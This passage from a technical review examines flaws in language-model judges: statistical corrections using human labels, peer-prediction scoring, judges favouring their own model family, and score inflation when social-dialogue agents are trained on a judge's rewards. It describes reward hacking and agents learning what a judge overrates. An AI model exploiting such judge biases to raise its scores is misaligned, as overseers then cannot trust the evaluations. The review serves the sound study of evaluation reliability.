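where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. In Arawjo's simulations the correction brought worthwhile gains once ρ² reached about 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 was not worth using. By this rule, GPT-4 in the original SOTOPIA study was useful for goal completion (ρ² of 0.50), borderline for relationships (0.31) and useless for secrets (0.05). Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 human labels for each agent or condition, and adjusting the judge's prompt on separate data. Otherwise the judge will fit the labelled episodes unusually well and the correction will be too small.

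Judge scores need correcting even when they agree closely with human ratings. Arawjo simulated comparisons between conditions that did not truly differ and ran ordinary significance tests on the raw judge scores. On rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that researchers often describe as "almost perfect". A likely reason is that the less noise there is in a judge's scores, the more easily a small bias produces a significant result. If a judge gives a long-winded agent an extra 0.2 points, its correlation with people barely changes. But with 1,000 episodes per agent and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference is only 0.09, so those 0.2 points would count as a significant difference between two equally good agents.

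The correction works only if the labelled episodes are a random sample of those the judge is scoring. Suppose the developer instead labels the 100 episodes that look most suspicious, and the judge overrates those by 1.8 points. The estimate falls to 5.6, which is 0.9 too low. Dropping items on which raters disagreed also violates this condition, as does reusing labels from an earlier version of the agent. To compare two agents on the same tasks, the developer should choose tasks at random and have people score both agents on each task.

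Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested PPI++, a close variant of the method, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. They took three pairs of models, each with between 414 and 494 votes, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict the winners. In each of 1,000 trials, they treated only a random tenth of the votes as known. A 90 per cent interval should contain the true win rate nine times in ten. Intervals from the raw judge scores contained it almost always in one case and never in several others. PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90 per cent of the time in every case.

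The corrected intervals reflected the uncertainty in the results, but at 27 to 30 percentage points wide, they couldn't distinguish true win rates of 45 and 52 per cent. The usual formula would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 known votes alone. The judges' verdicts were too weakly correlated with users' to reduce the labelling needed, with a squared correlation of only about 0.2 for even the best combination of judges.

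The corrected estimate also reflects any fault in the human labels. If raters broadly accepted A but the form's design produced a 7–3 win for B, the estimate will move towards B.

### Scoring judgements without a correct answer

Peer prediction needs no gold label. Miller and colleagues proposed the original version in 2005 for reports that nobody can verify. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that it scores a report by how well it predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. If two people have looked closely at the same thing, each one's report should help predict the other's, while a report full of generalities predicts little.

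Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned this into a score for written judgements, called GEM. It needs a judgement to score, *x*, and another judgement of the same item, *y*, which doesn't have to be especially good. A language model estimates how probable *y* is with and without *x* in its prompt:

score = log Pr(y | x) − log Pr(y).

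Suppose two judges write critiques of the car sale, and the second mentions that the buyer saw through an invented rival offer. If the first critique also describes the bluff, it might raise the probability of the second critique from 0.02 to 0.08, for a score of ln(0.08/0.02) ≈ 1.39. If the first critique is only "The seller was friendly and professional", the probability might stay at 0.02, for a score of zero. Real texts have far smaller probabilities, but the calculation is the same.

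Two critiques can also predict each other because they share a style or repeat obvious facts. Xu and colleagues therefore have a model first rewrite both texts in a standard form. A second version of the score also conditions both probabilities on a synopsis of the item, so a critique gets no credit for repeating it. They tested the scores mainly on reviews of academic papers, where the scores agreed with human quality ratings about as well as a GPT-4o judge did. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review significantly raised the GPT-4o judge's scores but not GEM's.

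*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) describes a related method, peer prediction, which scores answers by how much they help a third model predict other models' answers. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. The experiments checked the results against known answers, so they don't show that the method can identify the better of two ways to comfort a friend.

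The method fails when judges share errors. Xu and colleagues assume that, given the item, the two judgements are independent, so that one can predict the other only through what both judges observed about the item. Even then, both may have observed the wrong thing. Imagine two judges that label episodes "good" or "poor", with half of the episodes truly good. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on

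0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent

of episodes, and the average peer-prediction score is about 0.07. Now suppose that both judges ignore quality and call the longer half of the episodes good. They agree every time and score ln 2 ≈ 0.69, about ten times as much, while telling the developer nothing about quality.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium of their method when everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. If those beliefs differ, it is still approximately an equilibrium when the pool is large and its members are drawn independently from the same varied population. Under these conditions the method removes the incentive to misreport, but it doesn't help if every judge honestly reports the same mistaken impression. Several copies of one model are also a poor substitute for a varied pool. Using human critiques as the peer reports, as Xu and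 colleagues did with published reviews, makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, because padding a text with empty sentences can impress human evaluators too.

### Whether the scores measure the intended quality

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection from measurement theory, the social-science study of how to measure abstract qualities. A measure is reliable if repeated measurements give similar results, and valid if the results reflect the quality it is meant to measure. Random error reduces reliability, and systematic error reduces validity. A judge's agreement with people supports only convergent validity, the kind shown when a new measure correlates with an accepted one. If the human ratings don't capture the intended quality, a judge that reproduces them won't capture it either.

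Chehbouni and colleagues illustrate this with SummEval, a set of news summaries that researchers often use to validate model judges. Its annotators rated fluency, defined as well-written and grammatical sentences, from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Of three later papers that used model judges, one supplied its own definition of fluency, one supplied none, and one used the original definition but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. One paper used a scale from 1 to 3 and another a scale from 1 to 100. With such different instructions, a correlation between the judge's scores and the annotators' scores doesn't show which quality both measure.

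A measure can be bad even when raters agree perfectly. In their 2024 paper, Guerdan and colleagues gave the example of raters who label a comment derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed list. The raters would all agree, but a poorly chosen list would give misleading results. Counting apologies would be an equally repeatable way to score a relationship, but an agent could score well by apologising in every sentence.

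Testing a judge by its agreement with human raters makes sense when people's reactions are part of the quality being assessed. In comforting, for example, a judge that predicts whether someone felt understood is measuring the right thing. Agreement is also a useful minimum standard for other qualities, because a judge that can't match careful raters on a clearly defined question needs other evidence in its favour.

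The reply is weaker for qualities that observers can only guess at, such as whether a relationship will last. For these, evaluators can use other kinds of evidence from Chehbouni and colleagues' list. They can check that the rubric covers everything that matters, including lies the partner never discovers. They can lengthen a transcript without changing its events and see whether the relationship score rises, which would suggest the score partly measures length. They can also test how well the score predicts whether the partner will deal with the agent again in a second episode. If a relationship score matches observers' ratings but doesn't predict what partners do next, the evaluator should report it as a measure of how the conversation looked to observers.

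## Do judges favour their own model family?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own or its model family's outputs beyond what their quality warrants. It can change how agents rank, whereas overrating every agent by the same amount does not. If the judge's scores are used in training, they will also reward its family's habits. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own work because the work is better.

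### Separating preference from quality

One solution is to keep the output fixed and change the judge. If a model rates its own reply higher than people or unrelated judges rate the same reply, the quality of the reply can't explain the difference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. For each answer,

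answer rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it).

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did on average. Suppose eight agents each sell the BMW, and seven outside judges rank one agent's episode 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8, an average of 5. If the agent's own model ranks it third, the bias is 5 − 3 = +2. If all eight judges rank it first, the bias is zero, even though the model ranked its own work above every rival's.

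All eight models showed a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places. The table lists five of them, with average ranks calculated from the published win rates and biases.

| Model | Rivals' answers it ranked below its own | Average rank from the model itself | Average rank from the other seven | Answer rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
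| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |

Win rates alone can exaggerate a judge's bias towards its own answers. By that measure, Claude Opus 5 looks the most biased, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly. Raw scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but ranked them far higher than they did.

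Judges also favoured the other model in their family. The two judges from a family ranked that family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer. But if judges had favoured only their own answers, the average would have been about 0.6 places, because half the rankings would have been neutral. Together, the two averages imply an advantage of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that judges that handle images as well as text showed a positive bias in nine of 12 comparisons between different Qwen-based models. That is weaker evidence, since 12 coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 7 per cent of the time.

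Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions, so their results show that judges rank their own families higher than other judges do, but not whose ranking is right. Comparisons with human work wouldn't be enough to establish family bias, because a judge that preferred its own output to better human work might favour machine-written text in general rather than its own family's.

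### Comparing replies of equal quality

In April 2026 Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried matching the quality of the replies in advance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the replies of 20 other models to 100 everyday requests, and the researchers paired replies whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. Each model then compared its own reply with an equally good one, twice, with the order reversed. The measure is

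self-preference = (share of pairs in which the model picks its own reply both times) − (share of pairs of other models' replies in which it picks a pre-selected one both times).

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest value, 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so it tended to prefer other models' replies. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own replies, nine significantly favoured other models' replies, and three showed no significant preference.

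Subtracting the baseline corrects for how consistently a model chooses when the order changes, but not for how much other judges would like LongCat's replies. If most judges valued some quality in them that GPT-5 and Gemini had missed, the formula would count LongCat's agreement with those judges as self-preference. On cases chosen to be close to the boundary, human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8 per cent of the time, so some pairs sorted as equal probably weren't. The two studies used different models and measures, but Ansari and colleagues' design handles this problem better because it records what other judges think of the same answer.

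### Uncertainty that looks like bias

A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It will then choose its own wrong answer some of the time without favouring it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's equally inferior answer while keeping the better competitor the same:

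excess = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer).

On a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6 per cent and other models' inferior answers 32.7 per cent, a difference of only 4.9 points. Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, subtracting the probability given to other models' inferior answers removed 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference.

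After the control, Llama 3.3 70B still had an excess of 23.3 points on a multiple-choice exam. The control removed nearly all the self-preference in mathematics, but only 79 per cent in following instructions and 68 per cent in truthfulness. Other language models decided which answer was better in those last two tasks, so the quality labels are less certain. Where the substitute answer came from the judge's own family, the subtraction would also have removed any family preference.

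Uncertainty could also explain part of Ansari and colleagues' results. Random errors pull an answer's rank towards the middle, so they would improve the ranks of the Qwen models' poor answers. They can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's bias, because the other judges ranked its answers near the middle, at 4.7 on average, while Sol ranked them at 1.7.

### Recognising one's own text

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for any self-preference that remains. An early one was self-recognition, a model's ability to identify its own output. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to compare news summaries. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well they recognised their own summaries,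 self-preference rose and fell roughly in line with recognition.

The researchers altered the models' self-recognition through training, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation between existing models. But the training also made the models more confident in their comparisons overall, which could have changed the measures of both self-recognition and self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference. When they attached author labels to the summaries and swapped them, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured the summary with their own label on one of the two news collections, but the labels had no clear effect on the other.

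Later results weaken this evidence. With their control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than those of other models. Ansari and colleagues also found that names had little effect on the 2026 models they tested. When they showed judges the models' names on 200 questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

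Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce self-preference by rewording the answers being judged. They used reading-comprehension questions with known answers and selected cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. With this change, Mistral Small picked the right answer 33.5 per cent of the time, up from 26.8, and Kimi K2 32.2 per cent, up from 28.8. The same swaps had much less effect when judges compared answers by two other models. Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and reworded answers in 2,500 comparisons.

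The experiment therefore shows that wording causes part of the preference, but it doesn't establish that judges favour their own wording because they recognise it. Mistral Small identified its own answers only 8.3 per cent of the time before the rewording, compared with 67 per cent for Kimi K2, yet Mistral Small's accuracy rose more.

In another experiment, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With the difference in style gone, the judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with. Rewording can't remove this kind of preference without changing the answer's claims.

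### Preferring familiar text

A judge may also prefer text that it finds probable, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures this. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the successive words of a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Wataoka and colleagues in which model judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is for a given model. It is 2 if every word has a probability of one half, and 10 if every word has a probability of one tenth. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, and text from a closely related model may too.

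Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether familiarity accounts for self-preference. Their judges decided whether an answer met each of a list of yes-or-no criteria. The researchers counted how often a judge passed criteria that the answer had failed:

ratio = (share of failed criteria it passes in its own answers) / (the same share in unrelated models' answers).

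Self-favouring can be measured by dividing the share of failed criteria that a judge wrongly passes in its own answers by the share it wrongly passes in other models' answers. A judge that wrongly passes 30 of 100 in its own answers and 20 of 100 in others' has a ratio of 1.5. Using a ratio prevents a generally lenient judge from appearing to favour itself. GPT-5's ratio was about 20 on programming tests and 1.54 on medical chats, where its leniency added about 4 points out of 100. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio on medical chats was 0.71, meaning it wrongly passed a smaller share of failed criteria in its own answers than in other models'.

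When Pombal and colleagues compared only the most familiar quarter of answers, those with the lowest perplexity, the average self-preference ratio for nine open models was still 1.48 in programming. Familiarity therefore didn't explain all the self-preference there. In medical chats and instruction-following, the ratio was close to 1, so there was little self-preference to explain. The result is a correlation within groups of existing answers, since nobody changed an answer's familiarity while keeping everything else constant. The least familiar quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to be useful.

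### Training on the judge's data

An agent can acquire a judge's preferences through its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, and trained copies of a smaller "student" model on each one's answers. They then had pairs of students compete, with each student's teacher acting as judge in turn. For a single student, the leakage is

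(W_own − W_mean) / W_mean,

where W_own is the student's win rate when its own teacher judges and W_mean is the average of its win rates under the two teachers. If a student wins 60 per cent of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 40 per cent with the other, the leakage is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20 per cent. The published score averages the values for both students.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
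|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Of the proposed mechanisms, this one has the clearest causal evidence. The students in each pair started from the same model and saw the same prompts, so their answers differed because of their teachers. Changing the judge did not change the answers. The leakage grew with the proportion of the teacher's data in the training mix, and it was strongest on subjective questions. The judges had difficulty recognising their students' answers, so the leakage does not seem to require explicit recognition. GPT-4 overrated social agents trained on GPT-4 dialogues, which fits this pattern.

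But Gemini was one of the judges in both pairings with substantial leakage. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have had similar preferences that differed from Gemini's. In that case, the size of the effect depends on how much two judges' preferences differ, and a judge from another company may be less independent than it looks. The experiment also doesn't show which teacher's judgements were closer to people's.

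### Errors that judges share

Models from different families can make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model had failed, so the correct verdict was always "not met". Five judges from different families still agreed more than expected by chance about which criteria to wrongly mark as met. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, is zero at chance level), was 0.31 for instruction-following and 0.15 for programming.

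Since the correct verdict never changed, agreement above chance must come from shared errors. The design shows that the errors are correlated but not why. Similar training data, difficult questions or misleading answers could each cause the correlation. Shared errors can also hide self-preference, because comparing judges cancels out any mistake they all make.

### Leniency towards everyone

A judge can be too generous without favouring its own model family. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, call this agreeableness bias. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judge one another's comments. Human experts had checked the comments from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25 per cent of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments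 (53.5 per cent) but accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8 per cent).

High overall accuracy can conceal this, because only about 7.5 per cent of the comments were invalid. The share that a judge accepts is

accepted = g · a + (1 − g) · (1 − r),

where *g* is the share of valid comments, *a* is the share of valid ones that the judge accepts and *r* is the share of invalid ones that it rejects. With *a* at 0.96, *r* at 0.25 and *g* at 0.925, the judge accepts 94.4 per cent of comments and is right about 91 per cent of the time. If a much worse model produced only 60 per cent valid comments, the judge would still accept 87.6 per cent of them. A real difference of 32.5 points would shrink to less than 7.

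Jain and colleagues tested only feedback on code and leave open whether their result holds for other tasks. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4 gave high scores for secrecy and social rules where people had deducted points, which suggests that model judges of social behaviour can be lenient about faults too. This leniency would count as self-preference only if the judge were more lenient towards its own family.

### Attempts to reduce self-preference

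Hiding the models' names, the obvious precaution, had almost no effect in Ansari and colleagues' study. In Mahbub and Feng's study, rewording helped when the judge's own answer was wrong. When they added the cases where it was right, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, including DeepSeek-V3, which lost 2.8 points. The rewording therefore sometimes led a judge to reject its own correct answer.

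Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better reply separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The reply that won on most dimensions won overall. This reduced measured self-preference by an average of 31.5 per cent across four models with high self-preference. It fell by 69.9 per cent for LongCat-Flash-Chat and by an average of less than 20 per cent for the other three. The judges remained about as good at identifying clearly better replies.

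Listing the dimensions may not be enough to reduce the bias. Ansari and colleagues' judges scored answers on five criteria before ranking them, yet their average bias was 1.22 places, compared with 1.26 in a smaller test without criteria. Those judges could give a ranking that didn't follow their scores, whereas in Yang and colleagues' method the separate choices determined the verdict. Pombal and colleagues also found less self-preference with yes-or-no criteria than with direct comparisons between answers, though it persisted even when a program could check the criteria.

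Asking judges for more reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference. It sometimes increased self-preference in Yang and colleagues' tests, and Roytburg and colleagues found mixed effects. Panels of judges from several families reduce self-preference but don't eliminate it.

### What carries over to social dialogue

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether judges favour their own model family when scoring social episodes. Such a test would have agents from several families play the same role, and have both people and model judges from those families score them. The evidence above comes mainly from question answering, summarisation, programming and instruction following.

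Ansari and colleagues' simulated medical consultations come closest to testing this bias in social interaction. Each of the eight models played the doctor in 200 cases, while Mistral Small, a ninth model from outside the four families, played the patient. The average answer rank bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places in consultations of every length from two to eight turns, about half as large as for written answers. But the judges scored the doctor's accuracy, usefulness, grounding in medical knowledge, openness to checking and completeness, not whether the patient felt understood. Nor did either side have a private goal that conflicted with the other's.

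Several findings suggest that self-preference could be a problem in social dialogue. Leakage was strongest on subjective questions, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference in the medical chats increased for communication criteria. In the consultations, once the judges saw at least four turns, doubling the length of the doctor's responses was associated with a rank 2.7 to 3.0 places better. Models also favoured their own conversations more when those conversations were longer than usual. Longer responses may have contained more useful advice, so these results don't prove a bias towards length. In SocialArena, the longer reply won only 51 per cent of human votes, although the replies there were much shorter and had a different purpose.

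Length, warmth and repetition are especially hard to classify as style or substance. In the original SOTOPIA study, GPT-4 used far more words per turn than people did and often restated what its partner had said. A judge from the same family might reward an agent for beginning every reply with "It sounds as though you felt let down." The reward is justified if the restatement makes the partner feel understood, which is part of what the relationship score should measure, but if the partner finds it patronising, the judge is rewarding a habit of its own model family.

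The synonym test is less conclusive here than it is for reading comprehension. Replacing "let down" with "disappointed" might preserve the meaning but change the warmth, and removing the restatement would change the agent's behaviour. It is also harder to detect in social dialogue when the judge and agent share a standard of good behaviour. A judge that favours early compromise will approve of a related agent that has learned to compromise early, however the agent phrases the offer.

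A direct test could compare two judge gaps. Let A be an agent from the judge's family and B an agent from another family, playing the same character with the same partner. If J is the judge's average score and H the average human score, then

family preference = (J_A − H_A) − (J_B − H_B).

Suppose a judge gives an agent from its own model family 8.0 and another agent 7.0, while people give them 7.2 and 6.8. The judge overrates both agents, but it overrates the one from its own family by (8.0 − 7.2) − (7.0 − 6.8) = 0.6 points more. For warmth and restatement, the human scores should include scores from the agents' partners, who know whether they felt understood, because observers who read the transcript may be impressed by the same sentences as the judge.

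## Training social agents on a model's scores

When a judge is used only to rank agents, its mistakes affect only the ranking, but when its scores are used to train an agent, the agent can learn whatever the judge overrates. The agent's scores may then rise faster than its quality. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) documented an early and clear case of this in *SOTOPIA-π*. They trained a small model on GPT-4's scores, then asked people to rate the same conversations GPT-4 had graded.

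### GPT-4 as author, teacher, selector and grader

The researchers first created training tasks by giving GPT-4 short prompts, such as "Being mad at my friend", drawn from collections of social norms and everyday situations. For each task, GPT-4 wrote a scenario with a private goal for each character. Training used 100 of these tasks, with ten conversations per task between different pairs of characters.

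The agent was Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, trained by two methods. In imitation, also called behaviour cloning, Mistral learned to reproduce conversations between two copies of GPT-4. In self-reinforcement, two copies of the agent talked to each other, and the agent trained on the best of these conversations. GPT-4 scored conversations on goal completion, and these scores determined which were used for training. Self-reinforcement kept the top fifth for each task. Imitation kept at least each character's two best performances on each task, plus others that passed a threshold based on average scores. The strongest agent was trained by imitation first, then by self-reinforcement.

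Wang, Yu and colleagues selected training conversations by their goal completion scores because, in the original SOTOPIA study, GPT-4's scores agreed most closely with human scores on that dimension. In the final evaluation, each agent talked to GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 graded the conversations. Across all 90 SOTOPIA scenarios, training raised the agent's goal score from 5.07 to 7.62, the same score GPT-4 gave its own performance as an agent.

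### What people saw in the same conversations

People rated 28 conversations per agent, two from each of SOTOPIA's 14 hard scenarios. Two raters scored each conversation without knowing which character the trained model had played. The table shows goal completion on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Agent | GPT-4's score | People's score | Judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mistral-7B | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
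| Self-reinforcement | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Imitation | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Imitation, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

Training widened the gap between GPT-4's scores and human scores from 0.36 to 1.42 points. The agent's score rose by 2.46 points when GPT-4 rated it (from 3.25 to 5.71) and by 1.40 points when people did (from 2.89 to 4.29), so the gain in human ratings was about 57 per cent of the gain in GPT-4's. This is score inflation rather than self-loop degradation, because the agent also improved by the human standard.

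The inflation still changed the ranking. The imitation agent scored 0.61 points above GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was the judge, but 0.53 points below it when people were. The fully trained agent trailed GPT-4 by only 0.18 points in GPT-4's scores, but by 0.96 in people's scores, which put it just 0.21 points ahead of GPT-3.5.

All these figures are imprecise because there were only 28 conversations per agent. The human-rated gain of 1.40 is not quite significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.059), and the reported test statistic implies a 95 per cent interval from about −0.1 to 2.9. GPT-4 also graded a larger set of 140 hard conversations per agent, where the gain was only 1.50 points, from 3.84 to 5.34. Adding self-reinforcement after imitation raised the score by 0.09 on that set, compared with 0.89 on the smaller one.

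Other human evidence of the agent's improvement is stronger. Its average human rating across all seven SOTOPIA dimensions rose from 1.04 to 1.95 (p < 0.001). The researchers also read nine conversations per agent in a scenario where one character wants to injure someone. The untrained agent went ahead with the plan every time, while the fully trained agent did so 44 per cent of the time, the same rate as GPT-4.

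People also scored the partner, GPT-3.5, which gained more from the training than the agent did. Its goal score was 2.98 with the untrained agent and 5.55 with the fully trained one, above the trained agent's own 4.29. When GPT-4 was the agent, it scored 5.25 and its partner 3.64. The trained agent may have learned to reach agreements that mostly suited the other side. A judge that treats a friendly agreement as a sign of success would overrate such an agent, although Wang, Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

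GPT-4 may also have become worse at telling the trained agent's good conversations from its bad ones. The correlation between GPT-4's goal scores and people's was 0.76 for the untrained agent, 0.73 after imitation, and 0.58 after both imitation and self-reinforcement. But with 28 conversations, the fall from 0.76 to 0.58 could easily be chance, and after self-reinforcement alone the correlation was 0.86.

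### Selection or imitation?

The wider gap has two plausible causes, which the experiment does not separate. GPT-4 selected the training data, so its errors influenced what the agent learned. It also supplied the dialogues that the agent learned to imitate, which made the agent part of GPT-4's model family, and GPT-4 may have scored it higher for that reason.

Selecting conversations by a model's scores tends to pick ones it rates higher than people do, even if the model doesn't favour its own family. Suppose GPT-4 scores ten conversations on a task, both its scores and people's have a standard deviation of 2, and the two correlate at 0.71, as they did in the original SOTOPIA study. On average, GPT-4's two highest-scoring conversations would be about 2.5 points above the mean on its scores, but only 0.71 × 2.5 ≈ 1.8 points above it on people's. The other 0.7 points come from errors in GPT-4's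 scores that helped those conversations get selected.

The agent learns only the consistent part of that error. If GPT-4 regularly scores conversations too highly when they end with a warm line, for example, the selected conversations will contain more of these endings and the agent will learn to write them. A random misreading of one conversation gives the agent no pattern to copy.

The agent trained by self-reinforcement alone never saw GPT-4's dialogues, so it comes closest to isolating the effect of selection. Its gap grew by 0.28. Imitation, which combined GPT-4's dialogues with GPT-4's selection, widened the gap by 0.91, and adding self-reinforcement afterwards widened it by only another 0.15. Copying GPT-4 therefore seems to have mattered more than selection. But the imitation agent also changed much more overall, so both kinds of error had more opportunity to grow.

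GPT-4 overrated itself by 0.64 and its imitator, Mistral, by 1.27. This is evidence against a simple bias toward text that sounds like its own, which should have led GPT-4 to overrate itself at least as much as Mistral. Mistral may have learned GPT-4's manner better than its bargaining ability, and GPT-4 may have scored that manner as if it were ability.

The other dimensions give some support to the explanation based on data selection. Averaged over all seven dimensions, the judge gap rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. It grew on goal completion, which GPT-4 had used to choose the data, and shrank on believability and social rules. If GPT-4 scored familiar text higher in general, more of its scores should have risen. But the gap also grew on knowledge, which played no part in the selection, and GPT-4's scores for believability and social rules were already near their maximum, so they had little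 room to rise.

Separating the two causes would take two more agents, both rated by people. One would imitate GPT-4 dialogues picked at random, so any growth in its gap would come from imitation. The other would imitate dialogues that GPT-4 had selected from an unrelated model's output, so any growth would come from selection.

The study also doesn't show what happens in a long loop. The strongest agent was trained with one stage of imitation and one of self-reinforcement. The researchers tried repeated filtering in preliminary experiments but dropped it because it needed careful tuning and brought little benefit.

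### Rewards for single utterances

Yu and colleagues moved from selecting whole conversations to rewarding individual utterances in Sotopia-RL. GPT-4o held conversations with itself and then gave each utterance a share of the episode's score. On dimension *d*, the raw reward for the utterance at turn *t* is

r(t, d) = G(d) · A(t, d),

where G is the episode's score and A is the utterance's share. The researchers rescale the rewards within each dimension to run from 0 to 1,

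r′(t, d) = (r(t, d) − min) / (max − min),

and average the results for goal completion, relationship and knowledge:

r(t) = (r′(t, goal) + r′(t, relationship) + r′(t, knowledge)) / 3.

Suppose the car seller's remark about the service history has rescaled rewards of 0.45 for the goal, 0.80 for the relationship and 0.40 for knowledge. Its final reward is their mean, 0.55. The minimum and maximum used for rescaling presumably come from the whole training set. If they came from a single episode, G would cancel out of the rescaled reward, and an utterance in a failed negotiation could receive as high a reward as one in a successful one.

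The reward model was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B. Another copy, the policy, first imitated GPT-4o's dialogues. It then wrote 16 candidate replies at each point in a conversation, and training reinforced those the reward model scored above average.

How credit was divided among utterances made a large difference. On the hard scenarios, with GPT-4o as the judge and the imitation agent as the partner, imitation alone scored 6.76 for goal completion. Giving every utterance the full episode score lowered this to 5.61. Giving each utterance the share of the goal score that GPT-4o assigned to it raised the result to 7.21, and adding relationship and knowledge rewards raised it to 7.81. When GPT-4o assigned credit without seeing how the conversation continued, the trained agent scored 6.69, no better than imitation alone.

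With GPT-4o as the partner, Sotopia-RL scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios and 8.31 on the full set, compared with 6.97 and 8.19 for GPT-4o as the agent. Yu and colleagues argue that their method therefore does more than distil GPT-4o, since a copy could at best equal the original. The gains over imitation suggest that reinforcement learning added something, but the comparison with GPT-4o is less reliable because GPT-4o supplied the dialogues and reward labels and then graded the result. In SOTOPIA-π, a similar judge rated a student model nearly equal to its teacher, while human raters scored them almost a point apart.

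### The argument from several evaluators

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting faults in the reward instead of improving at what the reward is meant to measure. Yu and colleagues conclude that Sotopia-RL's gains don't come from reward hacking, because they persist with five judges and five partners and also appear in human ratings. The table shows goal completion on the hard scenarios, always with the imitation agent as the partner.

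| Evaluator | Imitation | Goal reward only | Three rewards (Sotopia-RL) | Gain from the two extra rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 6.76 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 | 6.49 | 7.35 | 0.86 |
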